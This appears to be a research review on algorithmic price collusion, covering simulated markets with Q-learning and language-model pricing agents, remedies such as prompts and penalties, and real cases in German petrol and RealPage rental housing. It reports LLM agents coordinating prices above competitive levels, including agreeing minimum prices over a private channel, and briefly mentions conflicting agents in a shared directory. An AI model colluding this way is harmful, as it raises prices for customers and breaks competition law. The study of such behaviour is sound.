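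Anderson expects the problem to grow. He argues that more aggressive training may make agents overeager, so that small mistakes lead to surprising conflicts even in settings meant to be cooperative. The shared-directory incident fits this description well, but one incident cannot establish a trend. He also notes that AI developers' system cards report hardly any tests of several agents together, apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated contest between vending businesses. A developer could measure how often agents with compatible tasks come into conflict by starting them in shared directories, varying the models and whether the agents share a request limit, and recording peaceful encounters as well as hostile ones.

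## Competing sellers that see only each other's prices

A truce between agents working on one codebase spares everyone some damage, but a truce between sellers makes their customers pay more. In most experiments, competing pricing programs can't send each other messages. Each program sees what the others charged in earlier rounds, sets its next price and learns what it earned. Researchers want to know whether this is enough to push prices above the competitive level, and whether programs that do so are really cooperating.

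### A market with two benchmarks

Economists study price competition with the Bertrand model, in which sellers set their prices at the same time and buyers then choose. If the products are identical and everyone buys the cheapest, a seller who charges more than the cost of making one more unit can lose every customer to a rival who charges a penny less, so the only stable price is roughly that cost.

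Most of the experiments below use products that differ slightly, so a seller that charges more than its rivals loses some of its customers but not all. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the share of potential customers who buy from seller i is

exp((2 − pi)/0.25) / [1 + Σ exp((2 − pj)/0.25)]

where pi is the seller's price and the sum covers all sellers, including seller i. The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy nothing. The seller's profit is this share multiplied by pi − 1.

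The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge. The table gives both prices and each seller's profit per 1,000 potential customers.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Profit at competitive price | Profit at monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 223 | 337 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 120 | 250 |
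| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 81 | 201 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 62 | 169 |

A profit index places an observed market between these benchmarks:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when each seller earns the competitive profit of 81 and 1 when each earns the monopoly profit of 201. If four sellers all charge 1.50, each earns 121, and the index is (121 − 81)/(201 − 81) = 0.33. But buyers can do badly even when the index is low. If all four sellers charge 3.00, they drive most customers away and earn only 34 each, which gives an index of about −0.4.

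### Why a price cut may not pay

*Who Leads and Who Collects*, by Lee (2026), gives an example with four sellers charging the monopoly price of 2.05. If one cuts its price to 1.50 and the others keep theirs, its profit for that round rises from 201 to 342, while each of the others earns only 79.

Now suppose the other three match the cut in the next round and keep their prices at 1.50 for three rounds, and then all four return to 2.05.

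| Round | Nobody cuts | One seller cuts and nobody reacts | One seller cuts and the others match for three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 342 | 342 |
| 2 | 201 | 342 | 121 |
| 3 | 201 | 342 | 121 |
| 4 | 201 | 342 | 121 |
| 5 | 201 | 342 | 201 |
| Total for the seller that cuts | 1,005 | 1,710 | 906 |

The seller gains 141 in the first round and loses 80 in each of the next three, so it would have earned more by keeping its price unchanged. One round of matching would not have deterred it, because 342 + 121 = 463 is more than the 402 it would have earned from two rounds at its original price. If the seller gives each round w times the weight of the one before, as in the earlier repeated game, three rounds of matching deter it when w is at least 0.76.

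The others also do better by matching the cut than by ignoring it, earning 121 instead of 79. Restoring the price afterwards matters just as much to them, because if they stayed at 1.50 for good, they would keep losing 80 a round to punish a cut that happened long ago.

### Programs that learned to punish

The modern debate started with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. They had two programs compete in the market described above. Both used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices from the last round. After each round, it updates the value of the price it chose:

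new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the new situation)

The 0.95 is the weight on the future, and the 0.15 sets how fast the program learns. If the old value was 5, the profit was 0.3, and the best value in the new situation is 6, the new value is 4.25 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15. The program usually picks the price with the highest value, but it sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on.

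Nobody told these programs to collude, and they could not communicate, yet they ended up charging more than the competitive price. According to Lee, they had also learned to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own price and then returning to the high one. This pattern, shown in the last column of the table above, is the main reason many economists took the result as evidence of collusion and not just of high prices.

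It was less clear that a business would ever use such a program. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out that Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and that competitors can easily exploit it. Researchers usually treat training as finished only when the program's preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take more than 11 years to complete that many rounds.

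### Language models told to maximise profit

A language model needs no such training. Fish and colleagues put pairs of language-model agents in the same market and told each to maximise its long-run profit. They did not reveal the demand formula or mention that the rival was a program. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans that it could read in the next round. The agents quickly reached prices and profits well above the competitive level.

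The wording of the instructions strongly affected profits. The researchers compared two texts that differed only in the last lines of the opening paragraph. According to Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, both asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first added an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In the main experiment, GPT-4 agents played 21 runs of 300 rounds with each text. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first text and were lower, but still above the competitive level, with the second.

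The second text changed what the agents focused on. It added no new facts, since agents given the first text already had the information that lower prices sell more. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the texts, but lower prices overall. With the profitability text, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. With the text about selling more, only 29% did, and the average price was slightly below the competitive level, so the earlier finding that prices are high with either text did not hold for this model.

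### Evidence about motives

High prices alone don't show why the agents kept them high. Fish and colleagues found that agents given the profitability text wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, they rewound finished runs to an earlier round, replaced the agent's reasoning with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the round again. The new prices were substantially higher.

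This is better evidence than a correlation because only the text changed. It shows that text expressing worry about price wars leads an agent to set a higher price. It doesn't show that the worry was justified, or that the agent had worked out how its rival would respond.

The researchers also measured how each agent's price followed its rival's. The coefficients that Garra quotes from their study imply that, with the profitability text, an agent cut its price by about 0.01 in the round after its rival's price fell by 0.10. If the rival's cut lasted, the agent's cut would eventually grow to about 0.02. Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with reward and punishment.

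However, a seller with no interest in punishing its rival would react too, and more strongly. In this market, the most profitable reply is 1.66 when the rival charges 1.92, and 1.47 when the rival charges 1.47. A seller that considered only the current round would therefore cut its price by about 0.04 for every 0.10 its rival cut. The measured response is smaller, so on its own it is weak evidence of punishment.

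### When the sellers differ

In most of these experiments, both sellers were copies of the same agent with the same instructions. Fish and colleagues report that their results hold with random changes in demand, products of unequal appeal, mixtures of pricing programs and a newer model, GPT-5.2. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion. The study used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, now an old model, and ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. Patient agents were told to give each future round 0.95 times the weight of the one before, and short-sighted agents were told to care only about the current round.

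The last column of the table is a conversion to the profit index. It assumes that both sellers charged the average price.

| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Both patient, one a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
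| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 0.00 |

Differences in patience and information weakened but did not end collusion in these markets. A price only 7% above the competitive level gave the sellers about a third of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the price, but the sellers took more than twice as long to settle.

The effect of hiding prices is what theory predicts, because a seller that can't see a cut can't punish it. If a cheat gains G once and loses L in every later round after its rival detects the cut, and the rival detects it with probability ρ, restraint requires

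w ≥ G / (G + ρ × L)

In the earlier worked example, where G and L were both 2, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the rival detects only half of all cuts, and to 0.91 if it detects one in ten. In a typical run of the experiment, the agent with less information kept its price at 1.60. Its better-informed rival first tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at 1.55, just low enough to take some of the other agent's customers.

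Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that five sellers failed to collude. These figures are too low because they measure every group against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Measured against the competitive price for each group size, prices were 46%, 23% and 15% higher. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but the figure for them is based on the lowest price in the final round, so even the cheapest seller charged well above the competitive price.

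The three sellers settled at an average price of 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. But 2.00 is also a round number that a model might choose without calculating anything.

Keppo and colleagues also tried GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, and found the same overall pattern in prices. Two patient agents charged 2.31, compared with 2.00 when one was short-sighted and 2.09 when one could not see past prices. The pattern reverses for profit, because 2.31 is so far above the monopoly price that two sellers charging it would earn a profit index of only 0.14, compared with 0.96 at 2.00 and 0.83 at 2.09. Differences between the sellers therefore lowered prices for buyers but also brought the sellers' profits closer to those of a well-run cartel.

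### Four models in one market

Real competitors may well buy their pricing software from different companies. Lee tested this situation with four sellers and four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. He ran 11 combinations 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

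| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
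| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. Mixed markets averaged an index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini and Claude together came closer to monopoly profits than either did in a single-model market. The market with one of each model was nearly competitive, but it included a GPT seller, and only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them.

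Lee explains the differences mostly by where each model starts and when it stops. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices during the first 30 rounds and then hardly changed them, so the market stayed near whatever prices it had reached by then. None of the effects of individual mixtures remained statistically significant after his main correction for testing seven of them at once, so this explanation rests on the overall pattern. He also used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, and stronger models may rank differently.

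In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept their prices higher but profited less. They charged 1.85 on average and had a profit index of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had a profit index of 0.87.

The GPT markets show why the profit index should be reported with prices. Their sellers earned slightly less than they would have under competition, but buyers were worse off than under a monopoly because prices had drifted far above the level that would maximize a cartel's profits.

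### Punishment or a failure to look for something better

Prices may be high because the agents have found a pattern like the one in the table of price cuts, where each holds its price because a cut would bring retaliation, or because they haven't discovered that a lower price would earn more. Lee notes that economists disagree about which explanation is right even for Q-learning, with some tracing apparently collusive prices to programs that stopped experimenting too soon.

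Wu and Zeevi (2026) show mathematically how such a mistake can arise in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. The sellers in their model estimate demand from their own past prices and sales. Some sellers, which Wu and Zeevi call oblivious, leave their rivals' prices out of the estimate.

Suppose a seller's sales are 2.5 − p + 0.4q, where p is its own price and q its rival's, and that production costs nothing. The competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, an oblivious seller that raises its price by 1 sees its sales drop by only 0.6, because its rival's higher price sends some customers back. It concludes that its sales are 2.5 − 0.6p, and the best price for that formula is 2.5/1.2 = 2.08. Two sellers that make this mistake will both charge the monopoly price, even though neither is punishing or watching the other.

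When the oblivious sellers experimented too little, their prices could end up almost anywhere between the competitive and monopoly levels, but prices moved to the competitive level when they kept experimenting. Wu and Zeevi also found that a seller that tracks its rivals' prices earns more than one that doesn't, so ignoring competitors is not a dependable way to collude. Their model has no language-model agents, but it shows that sellers learning independently can reach high prices without cooperating.

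In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested simpler programs, using seven standard learning methods, in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. After 10 million rounds, prices had reached the competitive range in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include a method called UCB. When two UCB programs played each other, prices stayed close to the highest allowed, although UCB learns only from its own profit and does not observe the rival's price.

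Language models did something similar in 4 of the 20 runs with four Gemini sellers. All four opened at 3.00 and stayed there, each earning 34 per 1,000 potential customers. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 543, or 16 times as much. Even if the others had then forced the price down to the competitive level for good, it would have earned 81 a round, more than twice what it earned at 3.00. The threat of a price war therefore can't explain why the sellers stayed there. They described the price in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they had failed to try another one.

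Lee's other runs are harder to interpret. After round 30, when a rival first went at least a cent below it, a Gemini seller cut its price in the next round only 22% of the time and a Claude seller 18%. Most high prices in these markets therefore did not depend on quick punishment of every cut. But many of those cuts were small, and a seller may reasonably ignore a rival a few cents cheaper if a price war would cost it more. The data don't show how a seller would respond to a drop from 2.05 to 1.50. A more direct test would be to force one seller to make such a cut in a settled market and watch the others.

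Prices also depend on how the business connects a model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that set a price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices could keep prices high, even when the cheapest seller took every customer. Other agents chose only every 25 rounds, based on a summary of their own past profits, and gave probabilities for a range of prices instead of a single price. When these agents played each other, prices fell towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in several ways, so we can't tell which difference matters most, but a regulator that examined only the model and its instructions would miss all of them.

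### Private messages and public listings

Sellers that can talk to each other can agree on prices without trial and error. In the same report as the codebase experiment, Anthropic describes a Bertrand game with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which part of the market.

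Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public board that listed them. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are not enough to show it, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition. Showing collusion would require knowing how far the common price was above cost, and Anthropic reports neither this nor the number of runs.

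The comparison suggests that messages make collusion quicker and more explicit, but sellers may not need them to collude quickly. In Lee's experiment, four Claude sellers that could not communicate settled on a common price within 10 to 15 rounds. It probably helped that they were copies and tended to reason alike.

An agreed minimum price is easier for outsiders to recognise than a pricing pattern that forms without communication, because the agreement leaves a written record. But the agreement is only a promise, and each seller still gains by going slightly below the minimum unless the others notice and respond. The same calculations about matching and restoring prices therefore apply to sellers that communicate.

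In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending businesses and can exchange messages over a much longer period. They can also trade with each other, so a seller might agree to a high price in return for cheap stock, or break a price agreement because of a quarrel over a delivery. Price agreements in the simulation are evidence of how agents do business generally, but they do not isolate the effect of competing for the same customers.

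### Telling agents not to collude

The easiest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave two patient GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, without explaining how to follow it, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1 and far below the competitive price of 1.47. At 1.04 each seller would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few businesses would choose to add such an instruction. The agents had no clear idea what a fair competitive price would be, and apparently avoided suspicion by giving up almost all their profit.

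Other experiments found instructions much less effective. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that chose how much of two products to sell, and the market then set the prices. Sellers in such a market can collude by each leaving one product to the other. A ban on collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it across 90 runs. Some of those agents also ran on GPT-5 Mini, so the model alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. The wording of the instructions and the type of market were different too.

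Garra tested three remedies, including a milder text warning DeepSeek agents that someone was monitoring the market. The table shows the results with the profitability text, which had produced the highest prices. There were seven runs of each kind, and the index here uses prices instead of profits.

| Remedy | Average price | Price index | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
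| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning reduced prices, but in most runs they stayed above the competitive level. Garra also reports that, with the warning, prices no longer differed significantly between the two prompt texts. Each text had only seven runs, so this is weak evidence that the difference disappeared, and the average price was still 0.13 higher with the profitability text.

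### Penalties and new competitors

A program calculates the hidden penalty and subtracts it from each seller's profit. The penalty is a running total of what the seller has overcharged, multiplied by a probability of detection that the program bases on how far prices are above the competitive level. The agents don't know this rule and see only that high prices earn less than they did, so they are learning from results rather than being deterred by a law they understand.

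By the last 50 rounds, the penalty took less than 5% of profits on average, because prices had already come down. A real authority would have difficulty copying this penalty because it would need to know the competitive price, which the researcher in the experiment can calculate from the demand formula.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties that the agents could read about in advance. Their "governance graph" is a public file that lists the states a seller can be in, what evidence moves it between them, what sanctions follow and how it can return to good standing. One program checks the public market results for signs of collusion, and another applies the sanctions in the file and keeps a permanent log. Neither program changes the quantities an agent chooses.

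Severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50%) to five (5.6%). Average severity on the researchers' scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8, so milder collusion remained. The contrast with the written ban suggests that enforcement caused the drop, although the graph also gave the agents more detailed rules. The system acts on signs of collusion such as sellers specialising in different products. In a real market, businesses may specialise for good reasons, and we can't tell from the experiment how often the system would punish them by mistake.

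Adding a third seller produced the lowest prices in Garra's study, even though that seller picked its prices at random around the old competitive price of 1.47. Ordinary competition explains part of this, because the newcomer lowers the competitive price for the other two to about 1.38. They would have had to lower their prices even if they had never colluded, but they went below that level, to 1.33. The newcomer's prices gave the other two no information and never responded to theirs, which may have made it impossible to keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues saw something similar when they paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning program that kept changing its price. The two never settled on stable prices, and the lower of their final prices was between 2% and 8% above the competitive level.

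## Pricing software in German petrol stations and American rental housing

The experiments above used simulated customers, but economists have also studied pricing software in two real markets, German petrol and American rental housing. The petrol stations could see each other's prices in a public database. Many of the landlords took rent suggestions from the same company, which also collected private data from them.

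### Working out which stations used software

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the authorities as it happens. The data do not show whether a person or a program chose the price. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues therefore had to infer from each station's behaviour whether it had started to use pricing software, which became widely available in Germany in 2017.

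Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the final method in a shorter article with the same title. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most clearly. If at least two of the changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter of pricing software. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. This timing supports the method, because a new manager or a refurbished forecourt could change one station's pricing but could not explain changes at so many stations at once.

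Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, so simply comparing adopters with non-adopters is misleading. For example, a station with a skilled manager may be more likely to buy the software and would have earned more than other stations even without it. To get round this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each of its stations would. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations, whatever the conditions at any one of them.

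This works only if the brand's decision affects margins through the software alone. If headquarters changed its general pricing policy at the same time, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of that change. In an earlier draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) partly addressed this concern by using the quality of local broadband as an alternative predictor of adoption, since most of the software runs over the internet. They got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

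### Margins rose only where every station adopted

Adopting the software raised stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15% on average. This increase alone is weak evidence about competition, because software that predicts demand better could help any seller. The researchers therefore compared stations with and without nearby competitors.

Isolated stations, defined in the draft as those with no competitor in their postcode, did not gain significantly from adopting the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. In the draft, margins did not change in two-station markets where only one station adopted. Better prediction alone would not produce this pattern, since it should also help a station that has no competitors or whose only competitor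 has no software.

The estimates changed between the draft and the final version, but the main result hardly did.

| | 2021 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of adoption examined | 3 | 4 |
| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in margins after adoption | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where all stations in a small market adopted | 38% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

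In the draft, the 38% rise amounted to 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

### Why a year's delay might mean learning

According to the draft, margins started to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. A built-in rule for keeping prices high should have raised margins at once, whereas simulated pricing programs take a long time to learn to punish price cuts. The 2021 review *Algorithmic collusion* rated an early version of the study as only weak positive evidence, but took the delay as a sign that learning probably mattered.

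The stations' behaviour fits this explanation. Where both stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. Part of this result comes from the method, because quick reactions were one of the signs used to identify adopters. But that doesn't explain why only the reactions to cuts increased, or why this pattern appeared around the time margins rose.

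The delay has other possible explanations. Station managers may have overridden the software at first and trusted it later, although its developers say that most customers let it run by itself. A station's first burst of unusual pricing may have been a trial, with full use starting months later. Most stations also adopted the software at about the same time, so "a year after adoption" usually means the middle of 2018. If a regional supply problem raised margins that year, the rise could be mistaken for the result of learning. The draft's data end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins in a typical market.

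Even if the programs did learn, they may not have learned to cooperate. Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers, described earlier, reached high prices by misjudging demand. Punishment is a more plausible explanation here because price cuts were matched quickly, but confirming it or ruling it out would require the programs' code or records.

### How a shared supplier links competitors

Nobody outside the industry knows which stations bought the same software. Harrington (2024) reports that a2i Systems' product was widely used in Germany. If two neighbouring stations both used it, their programs may not have learned independently, since one supplier had designed both and could have seen both stations' data. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software for this reason.

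The shared supplier is easier to identify in American rental housing. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that suggests a rent for each type of flat and length of lease. Its main product was YieldStar. In December 2017 RealPage bought the other leading product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), but kept the two running separately. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, cite a report that managers accepted 80% to 90% of RealPage's suggestions.

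A common measure of market concentration adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopolist scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Ownership of the large blocks of flats in Calder-Wang and Kim's sample scored below 80 in each city, equivalent to more than 125 landlords of equal size. When the researchers grouped landlords by pricing software, Seattle's score approached 3,000, equivalent to between three and four landlords of equal size. Measuring concentration by ownership alone would therefore miss most of the potential for coordination.

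A software supplier can link its customers by pooling their data. A landlord that learns from other landlords' signed leases that demand is rising can raise its rent sooner, even if it cares only about its own profit. The supplier can also link its customers by recommending rents that are best for them as a group. Either link can exist without the other, and neither requires landlords to talk to each other. Programs that learn independently need neither link, because each can respond to the prices its rivals have published.

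The recommendations depend on an estimate of price elasticity, which is the percentage of customers a seller loses when it raises its price by 1%. If the elasticity is e, the most profitable price is

cost × e / (e − 1)

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that demand for a typical building has an elasticity of 3.26 if other rents stay the same. If letting a flat costs $1,000 a month, the most profitable rent is therefore $1,442. When competing buildings raise their rents together, tenants have fewer cheaper alternatives, so each building loses fewer tenants. If this lowers the elasticity to 3, the most profitable rent rises to $1,500. In this example, a single choice in the supplier's code to use the lower elasticity would add $58 a month to every tenant's rent. It is not publicly known which elasticity RealPage used.

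The software supplier has reasons to recommend either competitive or coordinated prices. Calder-Wang and Kim cite Harrington's argument that a supplier should recommend competitive prices, because landlords would hesitate to buy software that sets their rents too high. But they add that coordinated prices become more profitable as more landlords join, which would help the supplier keep its customers.

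### Estimating the effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim combined their own records of which management companies used pricing software with annual rents and occupancy rates for large buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They found that the software helped landlords respond to the market. Buildings that used it had lower rents and higher occupancy than similar buildings without it during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but higher rents and lower occupancy during the recovery.

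Lower rents in a recession do not rule out coordination, as some invented monthly rents show.

| | Weak market | Strong market |
|---|---|---|
| No software, and the same rent in all conditions | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Software, with each landlord acting alone | $1,400 | $1,600 |
| Software, with landlords coordinating | $1,430 | $1,640 |

In a weak market, tenants pay less when landlords use the software, but they save less if it also coordinates rents. Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods to separate the effect of coordination from that of following the market. Where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. If the software only helped landlords follow the market, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. The number of nearby buildings with the rival product made no significant difference.

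Higher costs in some neighbourhoods could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers also ran a more formal test in ten cities. They estimated how renters choose between buildings, then calculated the markups landlords would choose under two theories. In the first, each landlord maximises its own profit. In the second, all users of the same software maximise their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives the cost that each theory implies. Under the correct theory, this cost should be unrelated to things that affect only competition, such as how similar the nearby buildings are.

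For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured the hypothesis that YieldStar users priced to maximise their joint profit, with a score of 2.93, and that LRO users did the same among themselves, with a score of 2.67. Scores above 1.96 are statistically significant. The test found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, when RealPage owned both products, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all the users from competition.

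The difference between the two markups is an estimate of how much more tenants paid because of coordination. The table includes a separate estimate by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* summarises.

| Estimate | Extra rent per flat per month |
|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2009 | $13.60 |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2019, each product's users coordinating separately | $24.90 |
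| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2019, all users coordinating together | $53.10 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $70 |

Calder-Wang and Kim's figure of about $25 a month is the best available, because they tested for coordination before calculating its cost. The figure is the difference between two models, not an observed rise in rents, and for 2019 it assumes coordination that the test supported only up to 2017. Across about 4.2 million affected flats, the total is roughly $1.3 billion a year, although the paper says $1.5 billion. The true cost could be higher, since landlords without the software may also raise their rents when their competitors do.

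The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates how much rents would fall if coordination ended. It does not test for coordination, and it leaves out any benefit from more responsive prices. The council counted users of both products together, which may be one reason its figure is closer to $53 than to $25.

Its result also depends heavily on the elasticities. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes two elasticities from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all large buildings, and uses a value between them that depends on the share of flats using the software. If a quarter of flats use it, the formula above gives rents about 5% higher than under competition. With the revised elasticities of 3.26 and 1.30, it gives over 8%.

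### Information or coordination

The strongest criticism of these estimates is that pooled information can change rents without any coordination. Suppose two landlords who each judged demand from their own enquiries begin to see the same pooled data. In a strong market, each can then raise its rent knowing that the other has the same reason to do so. Their rents move together, although each landlord sets its own independently. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, develops a method for separating this effect from collusion. Two of its four authors wrote the $25 study and evidently regard the question as open.

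The earlier study found that rents were higher in neighbourhoods with more users of the software in nearly every year. This counts against a pure information effect, because better information should lower rents when demand is weak. But the comparison depends on costs being similar across neighbourhoods.

The software could also have misestimated demand, as Wu and Zeevi's sellers did, and recommended rents that only look coordinated. Calder-Wang and Kim cannot rule this out because they had no access to the code.

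An article published by PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, makes a different objection, that the models leave out limited capacity. When nearly all flats are full, a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a competitor, so competition does less to hold down rents and landlords gain less by coordinating. The article suggests that this explains why the estimated effect is so small. If so, it would be wrong to apply the $25 estimate to cities with many empty flats.

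Studies of other markets mostly concern simpler software. Calder-Wang and Kim cite two studies that found higher prices where online sellers used repricers, programs that set a price by a fixed rule based on a rival's price. None of this research identifies sellers that use language models. The petrol data end in 2018 and the rent data in 2019, before businesses could have used such models to set prices, so they cannot confirm the results of experiments with language-model sellers.

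### The cases against RealPage and its customers

American competition law bans agreements that restrain trade, but charging a high price is not in itself illegal. The case against RealPage therefore depends on whether landlords who never spoke to each other had an agreement. In a filing about the landlord Willow Bridge, the Justice Department (2026) argues that they did, because they licensed the same software, supplied it with private data, and understood that its likely effect was to align their prices.

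The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and reached a settlement in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says that the settlement prohibits the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor and, according to a department press release, stop discussing pricing strategies at meetings about the software. The proposed terms still allowed RealPage to train its models on private lease data that was at least a year old.

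A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and its lawyer told National Mortgage Professional that the settlement confirms its software changes are legal. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that a group favouring stricter enforcement criticised the settlement, and that the government insisted the settlement fully resolved the problem.

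Many landlords have settled too. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that LivCor settled with nine state attorneys general for $7 million. In October 2026 a judge in Tennessee approved payments of $359.9 million from 41 companies to tenants. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the companies deny breaking the law and that the tenants' case against RealPage continues. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's case was also still active in May. These settlements change what the companies may do, but they do not establish that using shared software amounts to price-fixing.

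### State laws and the gap that remains

McQuade (2025) argues in a law review that existing competition law does not deal adequately with schemes like RealPage's, and that new laws should target the features that make them harmful. California and New York both enacted laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt a price the algorithm recommends. New York's law, as enacted, applies only to rents but goes further, treating a landlord as party to an unlawful agreement if it knowingly or recklessly follows software that combines several landlords' data to recommend rents.

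Neither law would apply to two petrol stations that run separate programs and watch each other's public prices. Banning the exchange of private data would not affect them either, because German law requires them to publish their prices. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries a company can adopt pricing software on its own initiative without breaking competition law, even if prices then rise.

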